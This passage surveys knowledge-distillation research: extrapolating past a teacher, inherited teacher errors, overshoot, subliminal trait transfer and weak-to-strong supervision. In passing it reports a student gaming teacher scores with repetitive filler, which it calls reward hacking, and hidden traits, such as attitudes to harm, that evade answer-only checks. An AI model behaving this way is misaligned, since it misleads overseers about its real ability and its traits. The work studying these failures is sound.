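A student that exactly matched its teacher would score the same as the teacher, so plain distillation has the teacher's ability as its target. Several methods change the target. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, push the student past the teacher in the direction that leads from a reference model to the teacher. The reference is usually the student before distillation. If its probabilities are $p_0$ and the teacher's are $q$, the ideal student is

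$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; q(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{k-1}$$

where $k$ sets the strength and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Setting $k$ to 1 gives plain distillation, and a larger $k$ exaggerates whatever the teacher does differently. They call this reward extrapolation. In the Canberra example, where the student starts at 0.3 for "Canberra" and the teacher gives it 0.7, setting $k$ to 1.25 raises the target to 0.77, so the student aims to be surer than its teacher is. If the teacher had moved towards a wrong answer, the method would exaggerate that as well.

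Yang and colleagues first made teachers by giving a 4B student more RL. In maths, the student scored 15.4 per cent and its teacher 46.0. Plain distillation took the student to 46.5 and extrapolation to 48.0. In programming, the teacher scored 61.2, plain distillation reached 60.8 and extrapolation 62.1. Another 100 steps of RL raised the maths teacher's score by only 0.9 points, so extrapolation wasn't just making up for a teacher that had stopped training too early. But Yang and colleagues chose a $k$ of 1.25 using the same benchmarks, which inflates a gain of one or two points. A $k$ of 1.5 could make the student worse.

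Extrapolation doesn't get a small student past a much larger teacher. With a 30B teacher that scored 59.7 per cent in maths, the 4B student scored 42.6 per cent under plain distillation and 45.3 per cent with extrapolation. A 1.7B student scored 23.1 and 25.4 per cent respectively.

#### Reinforcing the student's own changes

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured where a teacher and a student disagree. The average size of the teacher advantage was 3.5 times as large at style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, as at mathematical tokens. Plain distillation therefore makes its largest corrections to how the student writes.

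Their method takes the size of each update from the student's own history. It works like this:

1. For each token in the student's response, compare the student's log-probability with that of its base model, the version before post-training.
2. Subtract the student's average of this difference at that position, so that only relative preferences remain.
3. Do the same with the teacher advantage.
4. If the two results have the same sign, use the student's as the training signal. Otherwise, skip the token.
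5. After each round, repeat the comparison with the updated student.

Suppose the base model gave "Sydney" 0.7, "Canberra" 0.2 and "Melbourne" 0.1 in the same example. Post-training has already moved the student towards "Canberra", and the teacher points the same way, so the method pushes further in that direction, with signals of −0.18 for "Sydney" and +0.38 for "Canberra". For "Melbourne", the two signs differ, so the signal is zero. The teacher now determines only whether a change continues, not the size of the update.

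The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks, with the models in non-thinking mode.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Plain distillation | Extrapolation | Reinforcing own changes | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B | 25.0 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| 1.7B | Qwen3, 30B | 25.0 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 73.8 |
| 1.7B | MiMo, 7B | 25.0 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 59.3 | 70.2 |
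| 4B | Qwen3, 30B | 36.1 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| 8B | Qwen3, 30B | 37.0 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 73.8 |

The 8B student scored 76.11 per cent, against 73.82 for its teacher. The 1.7B student reached 43 per cent with plain distillation from the 30B teacher, 53 with a different training signal, and 59 with a different teacher that scored slightly lower than the 30B. So a student's final score under one teacher and one method is only a lower bound on what it can absorb.

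#### What the extra gains consist of

When Fang and colleagues reinforced every change in the student, whether or not the teacher agreed with it, accuracy fell to zero on all six benchmarks. When they kept using the changes from before distillation instead of updating them each round, the 1.7B student with the 4B teacher reached 34.5 per cent, less than with plain distillation.

The student also spread its probability over fewer options during training. In one run with the 30B teacher, its entropy was about half that of a student trained with plain distillation. One would expect this if the method makes the student more consistent at things it can already do.

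The 8B student's result fits that account, because the same model could already reach a similar score in thinking mode. In *Solving Without Stopping*, Qwen3-8B solved 16.3 per cent of AIME 2026 in non-thinking mode and 67.4 per cent in thinking mode. Fang and colleagues' 8B student rose from 15.4 to 67.5 per cent on the same competition, still in non-thinking mode. The two papers score answers differently, so the near-perfect match is partly coincidence. But in the run where Fang and colleagues tracked response length, it grew from about 1,700 tokens to about 6,000 within 20 steps under all three methods. Much of the gain may therefore come from the student reasoning at length in a mode where it normally answers briefly. The student passed a teacher that also answers without a separate reasoning phase, and it may have done so with an ability it had before distillation.

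The same caution applies to Yang and colleagues' 4B student, which also trained in non-thinking mode. In Wu and colleagues' self-teaching experiments, a 4B Qwen3 model's score on competition problems rose from about 18 per cent to 62 per cent just by using extended reasoning.

Testing whether a student has gone beyond what it could do before requires comparing its p@n before and after distillation, with the starting student allowed to reason at length. Neither paper does this. Ge and colleagues tested five distillation methods, including extrapolation, on a 1.7B student with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. All five raised p@1 on each of four maths benchmarks, but at 1,024 attempts, students trained with several of the methods did worse than the undistilled student.

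## Which teacher errors the student inherits

Distillation trains a student to match its teacher whether or not the teacher is right. The student can copy wrong answers, lose correct solutions that differ from what the teacher would have done, or learn to write text that the teacher scores highly but would almost never produce. In a cascade, the next teacher may correct or reinforce these errors.

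### Copied wrong answers

The clearest count of copied mistakes comes from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers into five small classifiers that pick out jets (sprays of particles) from top quarks. They compared each of the 30 distilled students with the same student trained without a teacher, and in every case the distilled one repeated more of its teacher's false alarms. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet (one that didn't come from a top quark), a student was more likely to get it wrong if its own teacher did, so the students were copying a particular teacher and not just failing on hard cases.

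Distillation was still worthwhile, because it removed many more false alarms than it added. The exception was the tenth of top-quark jets on which the teacher was least confident. The teacher mistook about half of them for background, a student trained without distillation did better, and distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes. These students also trained on the true labels, which could correct the teacher's errors, whereas a student trained only on its teacher's probabilities lacks that correction.

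Theory also suggests that students inherit their teachers' errors. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), an analysis of small networks, a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error. According to *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a student can inherit a persistent error even with abundant data. Imperfect imitation isn't always safer, since the experiments in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) suggest that a student may amplify the bias that remains in a partly debiased teacher.

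Whether a student language model inherits a teacher's error depends partly on which direction of KL the developer uses and whether the student already makes the error. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to score eight items and return a list, and fine-tuned the teachers to end the list one item early. The teachers then did so in about a fifth of their sampled outputs, while the students almost never did before distillation. After 42 steps of on-policy distillation, the students' error rate had risen by 13 to 23 percentage points in four model families with forward KL, but by less than 0.05 points with reverse KL.

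As with rare good solutions, the reason is that reverse KL barely changes a token that the student almost never chooses. If the student makes an error with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$, the student's log-odds of making it change at the rate

$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $q$ at 0.2 and $p$ at 0.0007, the rate is about 0.008$\eta$ for reverse KL and 0.4$\eta$ for forward KL, a difference of nearly 50 times. Measured speeds didn't follow the formula closely, but a direct test supports the explanation. Li, Jiang and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL gradient to the size of the forward-KL one at the point where the list could end early, and changed nothing else. The students then picked up the error in every run.

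Reverse KL gives the student only limited protection against a teacher's errors. When training lasted 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight runs with one student acquired the error at the teacher's full rate. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.11 per cent of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. In a cascade, a first teacher could therefore leave the student making an error occasionally, and a second teacher with the same flaw would amplify it.

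The error can also be hard to see. The Qwen3 students' outputs stayed almost perfect when the model always took its most likely token, but sampled outputs contained the error at the teacher's rate. Developers should therefore check sampled outputs each time they switch teachers.

A teacher that sees hints the student can't, like the one behind the collapse described earlier, can also lead the student to imitate choices that depend on those hints. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the tokens worth learning by giving the hints to a copy of the student as well and comparing that copy with the teacher. Where the two still differ a lot, the teacher's advantage probably comes from skill. Ignoring the fifth of tokens with the largest differences cut the early gain from distillation by about half.

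### Correct choices the teacher would not have made

Distillation can also train a student out of behaviour that works. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, studied agents that act step by step in text-based simulations of a household (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a science lab (ScienceWorld). They distilled a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model from a 27-billion-parameter one, and a small Gemma model from a 31-billion-parameter one, using forward KL on the students' own attempts. The table shows success rates in per cent, with their proposed remedy in the last column.

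| Setting | Student before | Teacher | Student's peak | Student at the end | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 11.6 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 7.9 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 6.1 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 16.5 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 27.3 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 22.6 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |

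In five of the six settings, the student passed its teacher and then lost more than half of its lead as training went on. Zhong and colleagues call this distillation overshoot. In the sixth, the Gemma student never reached its teacher. Zhong and colleagues picked the peaks using test scores, which makes the peaks look slightly better than a developer could expect.

They explain the pattern by noting that distillation repairs the student's weak decisions and erodes its good ones at different speeds. Under forward KL, training lowers the logit of every token to which the student gives more probability than the teacher does, even if choosing that token led to success. In one household task, the Qwen student had to heat an apple but almost never went to the microwave. Fifteen updates raised the probability of that step from about 0.0001 to 0.87. Meanwhile, the probability of the next step, "heat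 apple", fell from 0.82 to 0.58 because the teacher gave it only 0.076. The student still went from failing the task to solving it.

After the peak, the balance reversed. Within five updates, the average probability the Qwen student gave to successful actions the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12. The losses were concentrated on tasks the teacher usually failed. Both students solved 57 per cent of these tasks at their peaks, but by the end the Qwen student solved only 31 per cent and the Gemma student 39 per cent.

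A simple example shows how a student can briefly outperform its teacher. Suppose a task needs two correct decisions and the teacher gets each right 83 per cent of the time, so it succeeds on 69 per cent of attempts. The student gets the first right 99 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, so it succeeds on 9.9 per cent. If distillation improves the second decision before it worsens the first, the student briefly succeeds on 0.99 × 0.83 = 82 per cent of attempts. Its success rate then falls to 69 per cent as it learns the teacher's errors on the first decision.

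In this model the KL loss falls throughout training, even while the student gets worse. A switching rule that waits for the loss to go flat would trigger after the student's performance had peaked. Stopping at the peak only partly solves the problem because, as with Nemotron 3.5 Super, different skills peaked at different times. The Gemma student's success on one type of household task peaked at update 15 and then fell from 74 to 28 per cent, while its success on two other types peaked at update 30 and held.

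The proposed remedy, Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation, protects individual choices:

1. Let the student attempt the task and record whether it succeeds.
2. In successful attempts, find the actions to which the teacher gives a lower probability than the student does.
3. For those actions, remove the teacher's loss, and add a penalty if the student's own probability drops below 0.5.
4. Distil as usual everywhere else.

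Removing the teacher's loss produced most of the gain. On ALFWorld, it raised the final score from 80.7 to 87.8 for the Qwen student and from 73.7 to 87.0 for the Gemma student, and the penalty then added 3.2 and 1.9 points. The method needs tasks with a clear success signal, and it also protects useless actions that happen to occur in successful attempts. Nobody has tested it across a change of teacher, but it should carry over because the rule depends only on the student's successes and the current teacher's probabilities.

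#### Weighting the teacher by its effect on the student

The advantage-weighted loss from *When to Follow the Teacher*, which weights each of the teacher's tokens by its effect on the student's expected reward, tackles the same problem. As in the gradient alignment score, $s_a$ is the student's chance of a correct answer if its next token is $a$, and $\bar s$ is the average over the student's own choices. The loss at one position is

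$$L = -\sum_a q_a\,(s_a - \bar s)\,\log p_a$$

where $q_a$ and $p_a$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Without the middle factor, this would be ordinary forward-KL training. With it, a token that would lower the student's chance of success gets a negative weight, however much the teacher favours it.

The student in the earlier algebra example succeeds on 50 per cent of attempts that open with trial and error and 20 per cent of those that open with algebra. Suppose it opens with trial and error 80 per cent of the time, so its overall success rate $\bar s$ is 0.44, and the teacher opens with algebra 90 per cent of the time.

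| Opening | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | $s_a - \bar s$ | Change in logit, forward KL | Change in logit, advantage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.06 | −0.70 | +0.17 |
| Algebra | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.24 | +0.70 | −0.17 |

Ordinary distillation penalises the method that works for this student, and the weighted version keeps it.

Measuring $s_a$ directly would take many extra attempts from each position, so the paper estimates the whole loss from the student's ordinary responses and their grades. When a response scores better than the student's other attempts at the same problem, the update raises the probability of its tokens and lowers the probability of the teacher's alternatives. The increase is larger for tokens that the teacher also gives high probability. When a response scores worse, the update does the opposite.

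A 1.7B student trained by the method with a 4B teacher scored 78.4 per cent on held-out training-type problems, against 73.2 for the better form of plain distillation. On AMC it scored 65.1 against 61.8. Its lead on AIME 2024 was 2.4 points, which is less than one of the 30 problems. The method brought no gain on a harder maths competition or on a test of coding in several languages.

The paper also tested how often the teacher's choice helps. In each of 512 student responses, the researchers found the token where teacher and student disagreed most, replaced it with the teacher's top choice, and let the student finish. The swap turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6 per cent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8 per cent. The researchers didn't compare this with swapping in another plausible token, so chance may explain many changes of both kinds. Even so, the result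 gives little support for following the teacher at every token.

### High scores for text the teacher would never write

Earlier experiments showed that a teacher continuing a student's unfinished solution goes wrong more often the more the student has written. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher often repeated the student's mistake. As the student's part got longer, the share of correct continuations fell from 82 to 29 per cent, and the share ending in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 per cent. A teacher that repeats a mistake will also give high probability to the student's tokens that complete it, and so reinforce them.

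The same teacher was much better at identifying mistakes when asked to list them. Between 73 and 81 per cent of the errors it flagged were real, even in text it could rarely correct, though the test didn't measure how many errors it missed. The results suggest that a developer could get better supervision by having the teacher criticise a response before scoring it.

The teacher's scores can also favour bad text from the start. When distilling Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Cui and colleagues reproduced a failure in which the student drifted into long, repetitive responses. Their successful runs made students more reliable on problems they could already solve, but did not enable them to solve new ones.

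| Measured on AIME 2024–2026 | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Average length (tokens) | 1,180 | 8,160 | 3,090 |
| Responses that hit the length limit | 4.1% | 99.4% | 2.1% |
| Responses with severe repetition | 4.2% | 38.0% | 0.0% |

The loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run, so the student was learning what the teacher's scores rewarded. RL researchers call this reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task well. The cause was visible in the student's responses before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked them by average teacher advantage, the highest-scoring ones were the longest and most repetitive, and almost none were correct. With JustRL-1.5B, the teacher in a successful run, the highest-scoring responses were shorter and more often correct.

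A likely reason is the loophole described earlier, in which filler tokens with an advantage near zero improve a response's average. Repetition works well as filler because both models can easily predict the next token once a response has started to loop. The teacher would seldom start such a loop, but it doesn't penalise the student for continuing one.

Two fixes worked. Ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised the average accuracy over four competitions from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent, even though only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training by then. This also helped with a 30B teacher, but gave only half a point with an 8B one. The other fix was to begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that the student rarely wrote the bad responses. That student reached 16.4 per cent, though part of its lead came from starting out stronger.

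Larger teachers didn't prevent the problem. Without either fix, students of the 8B and 30B teachers were about as accurate as students of the 4B teacher, and Cui and colleagues saw a similar failure pattern. In a cascade, a developer could run the ranking test before each change of teacher, since it needs only a sample of the current student's responses and the new teacher's scores for them. If the longest and most repetitive responses rank highest, the student needs a warm-up or a different teacher.

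### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits can pass to a student through data that seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every response that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

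In the original experiments, the teacher's trait passed to the student when the two shared a starting model or were very similar. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, the teacher is the starting model plus a small parameter shift that affects everything it writes, including its numbers. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to reproduce those numbers tends to shift in the same direction, so it picks up the trait too. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied an extreme case in a small image classifier. A student trained only on random noise learned to recognise digits if it started from the same parameters as its teacher. When the student learned from several teachers at once, their signals cancelled out.

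Later tests show that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) used small models whose initial parameters and training data they could compare. For each type of teacher-student pair, the table shows how often the student's preference for an animal rose above that of every control student, and the median rise in those runs. The first four rows are for 160-million-parameter Pythia models.

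| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models. But in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a separately trained student acquired the trait just as well as one that shared the teacher's starting point, because the trait passed through relationships between tokens that models develop independently.

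The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model's parameters, and only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large. It mostly disappeared when they tested the student with opening instructions different from those used in training. In one case, the student's preference for wolves was 50 per cent with the same instructions and 13 per cent with none, compared with 9 per cent before training. But Tang and colleagues found some transfer without LoRA in one small model, so the effect isn't purely an artefact of that method.

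On-policy distillation may pass on traits more easily, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Tang and colleagues found that it transferred traits more consistently, and with less training, than fine-tuning on numbers did. Part of the signal was visible in the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that preferred bears had bear-related words among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did, even on text that never mentioned animals. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer but didn't eliminate it.

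Students can also inherit a teacher's attitude to harm. In *Imprinting* (2026), three students learned from versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that researchers had made more accepting of harm or more averse to it. All three shifted toward their teacher's attitude while getting better at the task they were meant to learn. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, which hardly changed one student.

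This suggests that, in a cascade, refreshed teachers are the most likely to pass on hidden traits, because they start as copies of the student. A larger teacher from another family is probably less likely to do so, but the student can still inherit its visible errors and attitudes.

### What happens to an error when the teacher changes

Suppose two teachers answer the same 1,000 questions. The first gets 300 wrong and the second 150, and they give the same wrong answer on 120. A student trains under the first teacher and copies all of its errors. It then trains under the second, copies all of its errors too, and unlearns 70 per cent of the mistakes that only the first teacher made.

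| Questions | Number | Student wrong after teacher 1 | Student wrong after teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teachers wrong | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Only teacher 1 wrong | 180 | 180 | 54 |
| Only teacher 2 wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both right | 670 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 204 |

The student ends up wrong on 204 questions, far fewer than 300, but a student that had copied only the second teacher would have been wrong on 150. The extra 54 errors are left over from the first teacher.

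Comparing the teachers' answers would flag the 210 questions on which they disagree, including 84 of the student's remaining errors, but it would miss the 120 shared errors because the teachers agree on them. If the teachers erred independently, they would share only about 45 errors (30 per cent of 150), but models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same questions. Finding the shared errors requires checked answers or a third model that fails on different questions.

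The 70 per cent is a guess, and no published experiment appears to have measured how many of one teacher's errors survive training under the next. A new teacher can correct a frequent error, as when Li, Jiang and colleagues built a student that often ran past the end of its list and removed the fault by distilling from a teacher without it. Their formula suggests that an error the student makes almost every time would be harder to remove with reverse KL, because the student rarely samples the right choice. If the student makes the error 99 per cent of the time and the new teacher 5 per cent, the initial correction is about a thirteenth as strong under reverse KL as under forward KL. The exact ratio means little because the formula predicted speeds poorly, but the difference is a reason to begin with forward KL or with some supervised fine-tuning on the new teacher's answers.

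Hidden traits can fade slowly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a preference for owls and passed the preference through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on numbers that the previous generation wrote. The first model mentioned owls in all its answers about animals, the next in 55.6 per cent, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value per generation on average. The researchers chose two of the three starting teachers because they produced plenty of usable data, so the rates may not be typical.

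With the model's usual opening instructions removed, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still leaned in the direction shared by the owl-loving teachers. Testing only a student's answers could therefore miss a trait that would return under different instructions. But every generation here learned from a model that still had the trait, and the next teacher in a cascade might not have it.

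The closest evidence on one student that goes through further training concerns style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 public models that other groups had developed from students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Ten of them had been trained further without any new DeepSeek-R1 text. The paper's method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source of all 12 from patterns of grammar in their answers. A teacher's writing habits can evidently survive a lot of later training, but its wrong answers may not, because later training usually rewards right answers and seldom targets sentence structure.

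Developers already running a cascade could directly measure whether inherited errors survive, with little extra work. At each switch, they would record which questions each teacher and the student get wrong. When the new teacher's stage ends, they would count how many of the old teacher's own errors the student still makes.

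## Weak supervisors, strong supervisors and the supply of stronger teachers

A cascade can continue only until the student overtakes every available teacher. After that, any further supervision has to come from a weaker model. AI safety researchers study this situation because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. When a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms that weaker model, they call it weak-to-strong generalisation.

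| | Cascade | Weak-to-strong generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Fixed size, usually smaller than its teacher | Larger or more capable than its supervisor |
| Supervisor | Gets stronger at every switch | Lags behind the student |
| Main obstacle | The student can't use or store everything the teacher knows | The student may copy the supervisor's mistakes |
| Natural target | The teacher's score | The score of the same student trained on correct labels |

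### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for some task. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those labels.
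3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the student trained on correct labels 90, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50 per cent. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

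| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the gap was small | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First fine-tuning the student on the text of the responses, without the preferences |

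Burns and colleagues think a student can outperform its weak supervisor because it already knows a lot about the task from pretraining, and the weak labels mainly tell it which task to do. That could make the experiment too easy, since the student may have read people discussing similar questions. The researchers therefore also tested image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. A supervisor that classified 56.6 per cent of images correctly produced a student that reached 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels, so the effect doesn't depend on the student having seen the answers before.

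The confidence loss gives the student some credit for its own opinion. If $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for matching a target probability. It amounts to training on the mixed target $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f$. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the student gives it 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.83, so the student keeps its correct answer. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

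The method is harder to use in other settings because the cut-off for rounding moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which requires knowing roughly how many of the right answers are "yes". It also did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the gap between the models was small. If the student is confidently wrong, the loss also preserves the error.

Without a correction like this, more training can make the student worse. A student that learned from unlimited weak labels should end up reproducing them, mistakes included, which would give a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the gap between supervisor and student was large. The student's true accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, much like the overshoot that Zhong and colleagues found with stronger teachers. Stopping each run at its peak would have raised PGR on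 the language tasks by about 15 points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) likewise concludes from a mathematical model that stopping early is crucial when weak labels are abundant.

### Two percentages that look alike

PGR is easy to confuse with the recovery rate because both divide a gain by a gap. The recovery rate measures the gain from the student's score before distillation, and 100 per cent means matching the teacher's score. PGR measures the gain from the supervisor's score, and 100 per cent means matching the score the student could reach if trained on correct labels. A student that exactly matches its teacher therefore has a recovery rate of 100 per cent and a PGR of zero.

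PGR also leaves out how good the student was before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports enough scores to show how much this matters. In the paper, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday social situations, where the supervisor scored 52.6 per cent. The paper's own measure, "recovery", runs from the untrained student's score to the score of the student trained on correct labels. The PGR column below is calculated from the paper's scores.

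| Training of the 14B student | Score | PGR | Uzunoğlu and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 78% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 97% | 87% |
| Weak labels that pass a filter | 87.1% | 100% | 101% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

The student had a PGR of 78 per cent before it saw any labels, so a high PGR doesn't prove that the supervision was useful. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The recovery rate isn't useful here either, because the student started 27 points ahead of its teacher.

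### When the student beats its supervisor

The best-known theoretical result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Write $f$ for the true function, $w$ for the supervisor's and $s$ for the one the student learns, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two functions. Under certain assumptions,

$$d(s,f) \;\le\; d(w,f) - d(s,w)$$

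The last term, $d(s,w)$, is the misfit, which is how far the student ends up from the labels it trained on. So the student beats its supervisor by at least the misfit.

The proof treats each function as a point and assumes that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Training moves the student to $s$, the point in the set nearest to $w$. If $f$ is also in the set, the lines from $s$ to $w$ and from $s$ to $f$ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from $w$ to $f$ is then at least the sum of the squared distances from $s$ to $w$ and from $s$ to $f$.

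A small example shows the effect of the assumptions. Let functions be points on a plane, and let the student represent only points on the horizontal axis, except in the last row, where it can represent any point. The supervisor is always at (1, 1).

| Case | Truth | Student learns | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student can represent the truth | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
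| Truth is off the axis, on the supervisor's side | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Truth is off the axis, on the other side | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Student can represent everything | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The theorem covers the first and last rows. It guarantees nothing in the last row, because a student flexible enough to copy its supervisor perfectly has no misfit. The middle rows violate the theorem's assumption that the student can represent the truth. The misfit is 1 in both, but the student is 1 worse than its supervisor in one row and 3 better in the other.

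Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this into a formula. For a student that learns by linear projection, as in the example, the gain over the supervisor is

$$\text{gain} = (\text{supervisor's error that the student can't represent}) - (\text{student's error when trained on correct labels})$$

The student filters out whatever it can't represent, which includes some of the truth as well as some of the teacher's mistakes. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which effect is larger, because the developer sees the same labels and the same student in both middle rows. A modest number of correct labels is enough. The formula also describes a cascade, at least for students this simple. When a small student learns from a strong teacher, the student's own error is large and the teacher has few mistakes to filter out, so the student ends up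 less accurate than the teacher.

Charikar and colleagues relax the assumption in a second theorem, which allows the student's best possible error to be a small number $\varepsilon$. The guarantee then weakens by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1, which could easily exceed the misfit.

Convexity is the other doubtful assumption. It holds when training changes only the last, linear layer, but fine-tuning a language model usually changes much more. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and to combinations of several non-convex students, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of students grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a more general bound that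 reduces to the original one when the set is convex.

Theorists have found larger gains in special cases. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports that in one simple type of network, the student's error can fall to about the square of its teacher's, so a small error becomes a very small one. It also identifies conditions under which there is no gain. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses a different setup and proves that training on biased weak labels doesn't recover the true function.

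### What later experiments changed

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) found the same effect in tasks where a model has to act step by step rather than answer yes-or-no questions. Strong models that learned from a weak model's attempts consistently beat the weak model, but recovered at most 39.4 per cent of the performance of a model trained on expert attempts.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the student often did worse than its weak supervisors when the data changed between training and use. The paper's remedy trains the student under several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and beat the alternatives by more than 30 per cent on shifted data.

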